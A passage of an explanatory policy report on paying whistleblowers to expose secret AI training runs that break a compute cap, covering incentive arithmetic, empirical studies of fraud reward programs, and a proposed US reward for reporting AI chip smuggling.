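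Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her report leads to a collected penalty (a = 0.1), of which she would receive 20% (s = 0.2). She also sees a 50% chance of punishment (r = 0.5) that would cost her $2 million (L). If M and K are zero, her expected loss is $1 million and her expected reward is 2% of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $50 million before reporting pays. If the punishment would cost her $20 million, the penalty must exceed $500 million.

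The next table changes one value at a time and shows the penalty needed in each case. None of these numbers is an estimate of the real risks.

| Illustrative case | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| Starting values, with L = $2 million | $50 million |
| Larger loss: L = $20 million | $500 million |
| Better enforcement: a = 0.3 | about $17 million |
| Better protection: r = 0.1 | $10 million |
| Legal costs: K = $200,000 | $60 million |
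| Stronger conscience: M = $900,000 | $5 million |

Cutting the risk of punishment from 50% to 10% reduces the necessary penalty as much as raising her share from 20% to 100% would, and no law could give her the whole penalty. Conscience has an even larger effect, because she would come forward without a reward if she valued reporting at more than $1 million. The reward matters for people whose conscience is not quite strong enough to outweigh the risk, and nobody knows how many such people work at AI developers. A reward could also weaken the moral motive by making a report look mercenary.

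California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation falls far short of $50 million. With SEC percentages and a 10% chance of collection, the expected reward is only $10,000 to $30,000, against an expected loss of $1 million. Even if the law gave the engineer the entire fine and the government was certain to collect it, she would at best break even. A single maximum fine also wouldn't qualify under an SEC-style rule, which requires sanctions of *more than* $1 million. A case with several violations might pass that threshold, but it would take more than 50 maximum fines for the expected reward to exceed the expected loss. The EU AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gives whistleblowers no share of the money.

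Daily penalties can also add up quickly. At the AI Kill Switch Act's proposed maximum of $20 million a day, three days of defiance would make the reward large enough for an engineer with $2 million to lose. For one with $20 million to lose, it would take just over 25 days. But the bill would probably not cover a secret training run.

A legislature could instead tie the fine to the cost of the run. Renting the chips for the example run would cost about $700 million at the price assumed earlier. A fine of that size would give the engineer an expected reward of $14 million, more than the expected loss in both cases. It would also be too large for a wealthy developer to treat as a minor business expense.

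### What AI employees have to lose

A loss of $2 million is plausible in this industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The amounts vary widely, and early employees and sought-after researchers may hold far more. Contractors and data-centre technicians may hold no shares. Because they have less to lose, the same reward could persuade a technician but not a senior researcher, who is more likely to understand the run.

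The terms of the equity determine how much of it is at risk. Shares usually vest over several years, meaning that employees earn them gradually and lose the unvested part if they leave. In a private company, even vested shares can be hard to sell without the employer's cooperation. After a listing like Anthropic's, employees can sell vested shares on the open market once any initial ban on staff sales ends, so the company loses some of its hold over them. They would still forfeit unvested shares if dismissed.

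Owning shares also creates a cost that the inequality leaves out. If a report leads to a large fine or a shutdown, the company's value may fall, and the engineer loses money even if nobody identifies her. Suppose she holds $20 million in shares and a successful case would reduce their value by 20%. She would lose $4 million if the case succeeded, so her expected loss is $400,000 if the chance of success is 10%. Anti-retaliation laws can't compensate her for this loss because it isn't retaliation. She also can't safely sell first, because trading a listed company's shares while she knows of a hidden violation could be insider trading.

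The inequality also understates the reward she needs, because it treats a 10% chance of $10 million as equal to a certain $1 million, which few people would. Suppose the engineer has $4 million in total, half of which she could lose, and each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her (economists call this logarithmic utility). If reward and punishment are independent, she needs a possible reward of about $87 million, not $10 million, for the gamble to be worthwhile. If her award is 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be nearly $440 million. Delay makes the gamble even less attractive, since she could lose her salary immediately and receive an award only years later.

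### Fixed awards and the right size of reward

A smaller reward that is much more likely to be paid might avoid these difficulties. A legislature could set up a public fund that pays a fixed award once an authority confirms a violation, whether or not anybody collects a fine. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice program already pays from public money for information about terrorism and other threats to national security. A fund would also work for a ban whose penalties produce no money to share.

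Suppose the engineer thinks the authority has a 50% chance of confirming her report but only a 10% chance of collecting a penalty. If she has $2 million to lose and the same 50% risk of punishment, a fixed award of more than $2 million, paid on confirmation, makes reporting worthwhile on average. If she is as risk-averse as described above, she needs about $2.7 million, compared with $87 million when the chance of payment was 10%. An engineer with $20 million to lose would need at least $20 million. That is a lot of public money for one tip, but it is less than 3% of the assumed cost of the run.

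Percentage rewards cost taxpayers nothing when a case fails, and they grow with the seriousness of the violation, provided that the penalty does. With a fixed award, someone has to choose the amount in advance, and it may be far too low for a senior researcher or higher than necessary for a technician. Legislators may also be reluctant to spend public money on fixed awards for people who already earn more than most of their voters.

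If the penalty increases each day, though, a whistleblower who is paid a percentage of it could profit by waiting. The risk that a colleague reports first discourages this, as does the SEC's practice of reducing awards for unreasonable delay. A fund could discourage waiting more directly by paying the most for reports made before a run crosses the limit and less for each week after that. This would suit a compute cap especially well, because a report is worth much more on day 30 than on day 140.

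In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) find that the best enforcement policy depends on whether people report to clear their conscience, out of concern for others' welfare, or to punish their employer. In the inequality, an engineer who wants a clear conscience gains M by reporting, even if officials ignore her. If she wants to prevent harm, M depends on whether the authority can stop the run in time, so a competent regulator may do more to persuade her than a larger award. If she wants to punish her employer, M rises with the severity of the likely penalty.

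Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, weighs the benefits of a reward against what a whistleblower stands to lose by reporting and the risk of false reports. A higher reward persuades people with more to lose, but it also makes a false accusation more tempting. If an authority wrongly confirmed 1% of invented reports, a $20 million award would give a dishonest employee an expected $200,000, before any penalty for lying. At an error rate of 0.1%, the figure would be $20,000. Penalties for knowingly false reports would reduce the temptation further, but harsh ones could also deter an honest engineer who worries that she has misread the evidence.

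It is therefore safer to offer large rewards when officials can reliably check claims. Under a compute cap, they can compare a report with chip records, electricity use and training logs, so a lie would be fairly easy to expose. A ban on systems with dangerous abilities would leave more room for honest disagreement and opportunism, which is a reason to pay less for reports of violations, or to pay only after independent testing.

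## Evidence that rewards change reporting and misconduct

The calculations so far assume that a larger expected payment makes an insider more likely to report. Economists have tested this mainly on fraud, because the United States has paid people to report fraud long enough to produce usable data. Rewards could lead to more reports, stronger enforcement cases or less misconduct, and a program might achieve one of these without the others. For example, it could attract thousands of tips too vague to investigate.

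### More reports

The best-known evidence compares health care with other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees were first in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

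"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" tested the effect of rewards by comparing health care with other industries. Employees in health care can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays for much of the care, but employees in most other industries rarely can. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

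Dyck and colleagues checked three other possible explanations for the gap between health care and other industries. Rewards could have encouraged false accusations, but frivolous suits made up a smaller share of cases in health care than elsewhere. Employees in regulated industries might feel a stronger duty to speak up, but they were no more likely to be the whistleblower than employees elsewhere. Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so more employees see what executives do. Flatter companies did have more employee whistleblowers, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for this.

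The main weakness is the small number of cases. The researchers had details on 27 employee whistleblowers. About 17 of them were publicly named, and only about five of those had filed qui tam suits. The comparison also uses employees' share of detected frauds. If journalists and financial analysts were worse at spotting fraud in health care, that share would be larger there even if health care employees reported no more often than employees elsewhere.

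*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a design closer to an experiment. Each federal appeals court covers one region, and its rulings bind only the trial courts there. Three rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, made qui tam suits more profitable in one region at a time. The 2002 ruling, for example, let whistleblowers recover more than the damages alleged in their first complaint. Dey and colleagues used 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012 to compare the change in affected districts with the change elsewhere over the same period.

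After a favourable ruling, a district received 6.9% more suits, or about one extra suit every five years for the average district, which had 2.88 suits a year. The number of suits in other districts did not fall, which suggests that most of the extra suits were new, rather than cases that whistleblowers, who have some choice about where to sue, had moved to the more generous courts.

The study can't show how many reports a new program would generate, because these rulings only increased an existing reward. The result also depends on three rulings, and roughly 2,500 suits from the period were missing because they were still sealed. Still, the study is better evidence than the health-care comparison that money itself changes behaviour, since the same kinds of employees reported more when the expected payment rose.

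Evidence from the newest programs consists mostly of officials' impressions. Mondaq's *Special Delivery* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a senior Justice Department official said the antitrust reward program had a "massive effect" on the number of cases. The same day, the department announced the program's first award, $1 million from a $3.28 million fine. The official may be right, but the number of cases could also have changed because companies became more willing to fix prices or because the department started looking harder.

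### Better cases

More reports help only if officials can use them. Dey and colleagues found that in the districts where rewards rose, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. The researchers interpret the longer investigations as a sign of higher-quality suits, because officials can dismiss an empty claim quickly. But investigations could also take longer because of more complicated cases or a backlog, so the rise in settlements is stronger evidence of quality.

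Officials might also have put more effort into those districts for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. To check this, the researchers looked at False Claims Act suits that the department started itself. The rulings had much smaller effects on these suits, so a general increase in official effort is unlikely to explain the results.

A second study, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018), took 934 complaints from employees who said their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct, and matched them with SEC and Justice Department actions over misleading company accounts. Regulators began proceedings sooner in cases with a whistleblower, and those cases ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences.

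An earlier draft of *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) covered 1,133 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. After adjusting for the seriousness of the violation and the size of the company, the researchers estimated that a whistleblower's involvement added about $77 million to the company's penalty, $39 million to employees' penalties and 22 months to prison sentences. It also lengthened the enforcement process by about ten months, or 10.9%, which implies that these cases took more than seven years even without a whistleblower. The published version covers a shorter period, so its estimates may differ.

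These figures probably overstate how much whistleblowers contribute, because the worst frauds are more likely to provoke complaints and to bring heavy sentences. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could, but company statistics can't fully measure how bad a fraud was. They also left out complaints that never led to an enforcement action. The complaints in the published study date from 2002 to 2010, before the SEC's reward program was running. The study is therefore evidence that inside information is useful, whether or not whistleblowers are paid for it.

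### Less misconduct

Executives who expect their employees to report them may decide not to break the law. This effect is hard to measure because fraud that never happens leaves no record, and a fall in detected fraud could also mean that companies have become better at hiding it. The SEC's program is especially hard to study because, as Berger and Lee explain, it applied to every listed American company at almost the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

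*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies whose employees could already claim whistleblower rewards before the SEC's program began with companies whose employees could not. Some states had their own versions of the False Claims Act. If one of those states' pension funds owned shares in a company, an employee who reported accounting fraud there could claim a state reward, so the SEC's program changed less for that company than for companies without such a shareholder. If rewards deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more at the companies without such a shareholder after the program began.

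The measure of fraud was the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to have misstated them. Scores in the newly exposed group fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. A 22% reduction would lower a company's chance of fraud from 5% to 3.9%. Earlier research by Lee found that exposure to the state laws alone reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

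An F-score is a prediction, and a company might learn to produce cleaner-looking accounts while continuing to cheat. Pension funds also don't choose their shares at random, so the two groups may have recovered differently from the financial crisis just before the program. On the other hand, the comparison misses any deterrence that affected both groups equally, which would make the estimate too low.

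Similar evidence comes from *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2018), which found that abnormal accruals fell by about 11% after the program was introduced. Abnormal accruals are income or costs that a company records without matching cash and that its normal business does not explain. Executives can use them to make profits look better, but some are innocent. The Dodd-Frank Act also changed many other rules for companies at about the same time, which may explain some of the drop.

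The largest estimate of deterrence comes from Medicare. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis matched several successful qui tam suits with Medicare's billing records and estimated how much less the program spent on the disputed treatments afterwards. The suits brought in $1.9 billion in settlements, and he estimated that deterrence saved nearly $19 billion. Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study* reports his estimate that the government spent at most $108.5 million on all health-care whistleblower cases in 2018.

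Leder-Luis studied cases that whistleblowers had won, but most suits never reach a settlement, so the tenfold return does not apply to a typical suit. Some of the drop in spending could also be legitimate treatment that doctors became afraid to bill for. His case study of fraudulent spine surgery offers some reassurance, because patients' health improved modestly after the suit. The study may also miss some of the benefit, because it does not count other kinds of fraud that companies avoided after seeing a competitor sued.

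Publicity may deter misconduct even when a program pays almost nobody. In 2013 Israel's tax authority launched a hotline with rewards and a large media campaign. It processed about 250 reports that year and paid only two rewards. Yet tax collection rose significantly in sectors where evasion was common, according to research summarised in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019). The campaign itself may have frightened taxpayers, so it isn't clear how much the rewards added.

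The SEC and the Internal Revenue Service told the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that their award programs encourage companies to obey the law, according to National Law Review's *Government Agencies Report Whistleblowers Increase Efficiency and Deter Fraud* (2026). This is an informed opinion, but the agencies have an interest in the programs, and it adds little to the measurements above.

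### Small payments and moral motives

Many people report wrongdoing because they think reporting it is right. Psychologists and economists have long worried that paying for such an act can displace the moral motive, which economists call crowding out. If the payment is small, the person may lose the satisfaction of doing a good deed without gaining enough money to make up for it.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel used a series of survey experiments with more than 2,000 American employees to test how legal incentives affect reporting. They described illegal conduct at a company, varied the incentives for reporting it, and asked participants what they would do. When participants found the conduct morally offensive, a reward added little, and a small reward could produce less reporting than no reward at all. Rewards mattered more when the conduct caused less outrage.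 The weakness of these experiments is that participants only predicted their behaviour and did not risk their jobs.

Laboratory experiments use real money, though usually small sums. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play an employee who could report a manager's lawbreaking. They varied whether reporting earned a reward, whether other participants could express approval or disapproval, and how clearly those others could see the harm. Rewards substantially increased reporting and did not noticeably displace the motives that came from other people's judgement. According to Spagnolo and Nyreröd, the reward had a stronger effect when the public could see the harm.

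Other experiments also found that rewards increase reporting. Klaus Ulrich Schmolke and Verena Utikal found this in a laboratory study of several legal incentives. In a tax experiment by Breuer, which Spagnolo and Nyreröd also describe, larger rewards increased reporting more.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Feldman and Lobel found harm mainly where the payment was small and people already wanted to report, whereas most of the laboratory work measured the average effect of a reward on everyone. A legislature that wants to avoid crowding out could therefore pay either a lot or nothing, and be most cautious about small payments. The Justice Department is now testing small payments. In October 2026 it launched a program that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health-care and benefits fraud (Legal 500, *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For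 Tips*, 2026). The program pays when prosecutors bring charges and does not require a large fine, so it resembles the fixed award discussed earlier. But $30,000 would cover only 3% of the engineer's expected loss of $1 million.

Badly explained rewards can also delay reporting. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that awareness of the Dodd-Frank reward appeared to increase participants' intention to wait before reporting. In follow-up interviews, some people seemed unsure whether an award depended on the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions. Anyone who believed it depended on the size of the fraud would have a reason to let the fraud grow. Even the declining award suggested earlier would prevent delay only if insiders understood it.

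### The British objections

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), advised against rewards in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to Parliament. After visiting American agencies and lawyers, they concluded that rewards would be unlikely to increase either the number or the quality of reports.

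They gave several reasons. Rewards could attract malicious or speculative accusations, or tempt someone to lure others into a crime and then report them. A court might distrust a witness who stood to profit from a conviction. Rewards would pay some people for what was already their professional duty, and multimillion-pound payments to bankers would offend the public. The American programs were also complex to administer and generated large legal fees, while nearly all whistleblowers received nothing. In Britain, fewer than 1% of whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty that could fund a reward.

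The regulators' one piece of domestic evidence was that reports to the Financial Conduct Authority rose by 55% in 2012 and by another 42% in 2013, without any rewards. Reporting can therefore grow for other reasons, but rewards might still have made it grow faster.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) reply in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* that much of the criticism, including some from important institutions, has no empirical support or contradicts independent research. Their argument is strongest on the number and quality of reports. The British note claimed only that there was no evidence "within financial services". That was easier to defend in 2014, when the SEC's program was three years old, and later findings by Berger and Lee and by Dey and colleagues have weakened it.

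In their 2019 survey, Spagnolo and Nyreröd roughly estimated that the SEC's whistleblower office spent about $2,300 per tip, while each tip led on average to about $60,500 in sanctions. For the tax program, the figures were about $600 and $30,700. They conclude that the programs would cover their administrative costs even if 90% of the money would have come in without whistleblowers.

That conclusion leaves out the cost of the rewards. If only 10% of the sanctions were extra, the SEC would gain about $6,000 per tip, but its minimum 10% award on the full amount would cost just as much. The government would then lose money after paying its staff. Rewards can still be worthwhile because they can deter misconduct, so the argument for them depends more on studies like Berger and Lee's than on the sums recovered.

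Some of the British objections would matter less under a compute cap. A court would not have to rely on a paid witness if investigators had the training logs, and a junior employee could hardly trick a company into spending hundreds of millions of dollars on an illegal run. The objection about duty would remain, especially for compliance staff. In October 2026 the British government reopened the question, following a proposal from the Serious Fraud Office, by asking for views on rewarding people whose information leads to a corporate conviction (Hodge, 2026, *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes*).

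### Whether rewards discourage internal reporting

The British regulators also feared that employees hoping for a payment would take their concerns straight to the government, depriving companies of the chance to fix problems themselves. Business lawyers have made the same argument about qui tam suits. Akin Gump's *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* proposes limiting awards to 10% for anyone who sues without first using the company's reporting system.

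Data on qui tam suits don't support the fear that rewards lead employees to bypass internal reporting. Dey and colleagues examined court documents from 1,666 employee whistleblowers and found that 897 of them (54%) had clearly reported the problem inside the company first. Most of these had gone to a supervisor or top management, and very few had used a hotline. When court rulings made rewards larger, the share who reported internally did not fall detectably, and a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points is unlikely.

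A smaller study, *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2010), found that nearly all insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally. In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki argues that the fear that rewards discourage internal reporting overlooks people's motives, since those who care about others are more inclined to report both inside and outside the company.

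However, all of these whistleblowers eventually went to court, so researchers could not observe employees whose companies solved the problem after an internal report. A larger reward could send some of those employees directly to the government while also persuading others, whose internal complaints had failed, to sue. These effects could cancel out, leaving the share of whistleblowers who first reported internally unchanged. The data therefore rule out a large shift among people who sue, but not a smaller loss of internal reports that companies would have resolved without a lawsuit.

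Rewards could also change what managers tell their staff. In Zheng and Nan's theoretical model, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, a manager who discovers a defect must decide whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it. Managers share the information when rewards are moderate but may withhold it when rewards are very large, so fewer problems come to light. No data yet support this prediction, but it matches the concern that a developer would hide the purpose of a prohibited training run from most of its staff.

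There is less reason to encourage internal reporting of such a run. If a team exceeded the cap by mistake, telling management might be the quickest way to stop it. But in the engineer's case, the company's leaders know about the run, so an internal report would identify her and warn them to hide evidence. A rule like Akin Gump's would reduce her reward because she hadn't alerted the people she was reporting.

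### What carries over to AI

A report from an insider may be even more valuable for exposing a prohibited training run than for exposing fraud. Journalists, analysts, industry regulators and other people who weren't employees revealed most of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Outsiders can detect fraud from evidence such as inconsistent published accounts or customers who have lost money, but a secret training run gives them very little evidence.

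Rewards are less certain to produce those reports. Rank-and-file employees filed about 59% of the employee suits in Dey and colleagues' sample, and upper management filed 4%. The researchers estimated the average whistleblower's expected reward at about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for a typical employee, and noted that this might not persuade senior managers. The engineer in the example has an expected loss of $1 million even in the milder case. A legislature can infer something about data-centre technicians from evidence that money persuades hospital billing clerks, but much less about researchers with millions of dollars in shares.

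Speed is a bigger problem, because a training run can end much sooner than a typical fraud. In Dey and colleagues' sample, the Justice Department took 409 days on average to decide whether to join a suit, and successful whistleblowers waited about four years for their money. The training run in the example lasts 145 days. Larger fines and longer sentences would punish the developer after the model existed. Call and colleagues' finding that regulators begin sooner with a whistleblower's help is more relevant, but opening a case does not by itself halt the conduct.

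A prohibited training run may also cause no measurable loss. Leder-Luis could put a value on deterrence because Medicare records every payment, but an illegal model may have harmed nobody by the time officials find it. In experiments, Butler and colleagues found that rewards work less well when observers can't see the harm, so an engineer might expect more blame than praise for reporting a run with no victims. Anonymity would help by protecting her from public judgement. Feldman and Lobel, however, found that money matters more when people feel little outrage, which makes a substantial reward more useful for a breach that many staff would regard as technical.

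Deterrence is the most promising effect to apply to AI development, because it works before a run begins and doesn't depend on a fast investigation. But a modest reduction is worth less when a single violation could be catastrophic. Across thousands of companies, a 22% fall in fraud prevents a great deal of harm. Suppose instead that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of starting a prohibited run in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 41%. If rewards reduced each developer's chance by 22%, to 7.8%, the chance of at least one prohibited run would still be about 33%.

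AI developers also may not respond as much as ordinary companies do. An executive who believes that a rival is about to build a decisive technology may accept a much higher risk of exposure than one who inflates profits and could usually stop without losing the business. In a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu that Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe, rewards and amnesty for whistleblowers strongly deterred a single illegal deal but were less effective when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. This result is more encouraging because a prohibited run may happen only once, although the staff who carry it out will usually have worked together for years.

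Experience with a cap would provide better evidence, but slowly. A handful of developers is too few for a comparison like Berger and Lee's, and a year without reports could mean that everyone had obeyed the cap or that nobody had been willing to talk. Inspectors could help distinguish these cases by checking a random sample of large computing clusters each year. If they found prohibited runs that no insider had reported, the reward would be too small, too uncertain or too little known.

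## A proposed reward for reporting illegal exports of AI chips

No American law pays people to report a prohibited training run, but Congress has considered a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would reward people who report chip smuggling and other breaches of export law. Large training runs need many advanced chips, and the United States restricts exports of those chips to China and some other countries. A developer there may therefore need smugglers to assemble a cluster for a large hidden run.

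At least eight Chinese smuggling networks have made transactions worth more than $100 million each, according to reporting cited in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, which would take nearly two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed in the engineer's case. A project that pooled $100 million worth of chips from each of the eight networks would have about 27,000 chips and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 108 days. Exposing even a few networks could therefore delay a hidden project considerably.

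The bill enforces export controls and does not limit training. An American developer that secretly trains a model on chips it bought lawfully at home does not violate export controls, so the engineer in the example could not use the bill. Smuggling chips would be illegal even if their owner used them only for weather forecasting.

However, export law is starting to restrict some training indirectly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that takes a first step toward blocking Chinese companies from using chip clusters that could train advanced models, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill covers violations of any regulation issued under the main export-control statute. If the new rule was issued under that statute, a data-centre technician could seek a reward for reporting that a Chinese company was secretly using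 such a cluster. The rule would still restrict only who may use the chips, so a permitted user could train a model of any size.

### What the Treasury's program leaves out

The Treasury's reward program covers money laundering and violations of economic sanctions. Export controls are separate laws enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A smuggler who disguises payments or sells to a sanctioned buyer may break both sets of rules, and a whistleblower could then apply to the Treasury. But if a company ships restricted chips without a licence and breaks no other law, the Treasury's program generally offers no reward. The bill would fill this gap with a program that its sponsors modelled on the SEC's.

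### Who could earn an award

Under the version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that the US Senate passed, anyone who voluntarily gives the Secretary of Commerce original information about an export violation could qualify for a reward, even if she is not a US citizen. This matters because people who see smuggled chips may work for freight companies or data centres abroad. The bill excludes federal employees who report as part of their job and anyone on certain government blacklists. An employee of a blacklisted company could still qualify if she was not on a list herself.

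The bill would make it hard for some of the best-placed witnesses to claim an award. It keeps the SEC program's 120-day wait for compliance and internal-audit staff, unless the company is obstructing an investigation or a report is necessary to prevent significant financial harm. An export-compliance officer might discover that a customer is a front for a Chinese military laboratory. That threatens national security but doesn't necessarily cause financial harm, so she might have to wait the full 120 days, and the chips could be running in China by then.

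The award would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine that the government collects. The House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* sets a $1 million threshold for the fine, as did its sponsor's draft, while the Senate version sets no minimum. If a tip led to a $900,000 fine, the whistleblower could receive up to $270,000 under the Senate version and nothing under the House version. Under the House version, the Secretary "shall" pay an eligible whistleblower. Under the Senate version, the Secretary "may" do so, and could therefore refuse to pay even when the fine is large.

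Awards would come from a new Treasury fund, which would receive the fines from cases that depend on whistleblowers. The fund would also pay for investigating tips and running the program. To receive an award, a whistleblower would have to submit her information under penalty of perjury. The department could bar people who repeatedly send reports it doesn't find credible.

### Secrecy, retaliation and deadlines

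A whistleblower could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, though the department could require her name before paying an award. Officials could not disclose information likely to identify her, except where the law requires them to give it to a defendant in a public proceeding. They could share it with other agencies and with foreign police, subject to whatever assurances of confidentiality the Secretary considers appropriate. A warehouse worker abroad might still fear exposure if local officials are friendly with the smuggler.

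An employer who punished a whistleblower could have to reinstate her, pay twice her lost wages with interest and cover her legal costs. She could sue in federal court, usually within six years. But the Senate version defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary, so an employee dismissed after complaining only to her manager might not qualify. The House version explicitly protects such an employee. Unlike the Senate version, it also forbids employers to impede staff from contacting the department. Neither version explicitly extends these protections to jobs outside the United States, and American courts usually presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress says so.

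The department would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure reporting portal. It would have 60 days after receiving each report to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. The Senate weakened the later deadlines before passing the bill. The first draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), required investigators to finish within 180 days unless a case was particularly complex. The version that passed requires only "urgency" and a "reasonable amount of time". The sponsors' statement after the vote promised whistleblowers an update every 30 days, but the bill as passed sets the interval at 90 days.

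| | First Senate draft (April 2025) | Version the Senate passed (May 2026) | House version (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fine that earns an award | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Payment to an eligible whistleblower | Optional | Optional | Mandatory |
| Time limit on investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | None | None |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
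| Money the fund keeps at year end | None | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The 60-day review is quick for a fraud case but slow for stopping a shipment, since a cargo plane can deliver chips overnight. The portal would accept reports of imminent exports, and officials could act on them the same day, but the bill would not require them to.

### Progress through Congress

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill on April 10, 2025. Representative Kean of New Jersey introduced a House version that November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. On May 20, the Senate adopted a rewritten text from Rounds and passed it by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The House then held the Senate's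 bill at the desk instead of sending it to a committee, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

In June Kean tried another route, proposing in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to add the House version to the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this annual defence bill every year for half a century, and supporters of stalled measures often try to attach them to it.

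By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures to the defence bill, Eastland reports. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories of them. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act was not among the three measures. The bill's final text was not yet public, and no report had confirmed that it included Kean's proposal. If Congress does not pass the reward program before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

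### What a report could be worth

Fines for export violations can be large enough to fund substantial rewards. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, that the Commerce Department said required a licence. If the bill had been in force and a whistleblower's tip had led to that fine, an award of 10 to 30 percent would have been $30 million to $90 million.

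A potential whistleblower could not know that her case would end that way. With the 10% chance of collection and 20% share used earlier, a $300 million fine gives an expected reward of $6 million. That is more than the $1 million expected loss of an employee with $2 million at stake, but less than the $10 million expected loss of one with $20 million at stake. If she thought the Secretary had only a 50% chance of choosing to pay, her expected reward would fall to $3 million. A freight clerk or warehouse manager usually has much less than $2 million to lose, so even an expected reward of $3 million could persuade them to report.

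### When nobody can collect the fine

Unlike Seagate, a smuggler may not be a large company with American assets and a reason to settle. Suppose a shell company in Southeast Asia buys $100 million worth of chips, sends them to China and dissolves. Export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the department could fine the company $200 million. The whistleblower's share of that fine would be $20 million to $60 million, but she would receive nothing if the government collected nothing. The House version would not change that, even though the fine would exceed its $1 million threshold.

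A whistleblower who reports a smuggler that can't pay a fine might still receive a reward if her evidence also implicates a company that can. The bill covers anyone who causes a violation, so an American distributor that knew where the chips were going could also be fined. If the distributor paid a $20 million fine, she could receive $2 million to $6 million. Whistleblowers therefore have a good reason to gather evidence against solvent companies, but little financial reason to report a scheme run entirely by foreign shell companies.

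Seizing the chips could be the most useful result of a tip for enforcing a development limit, because seized chips cannot be used to train anything. Yet the bill provides no award for it. Its opening provision directs the Secretary to reward information that leads to either fines or forfeiture of property, but its rules on awards cover only fines. If customs officers acted on a tip and seized $50 million worth of chips at an airport, but nobody paid a fine, the whistleblower would get nothing. Applying the percentages for fines to forfeited property would give her $5 million to $15 million. Congress could also let the fund pay a fixed award for a confirmed diversion, even if the chips were already gone.

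### Megaspeed and the limits of information

A current investigation raises doubts about whether more tips would be enough. The Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads the investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The diversion is only an allegation, and Megaspeed describes itself as a legitimate company that follows the law.

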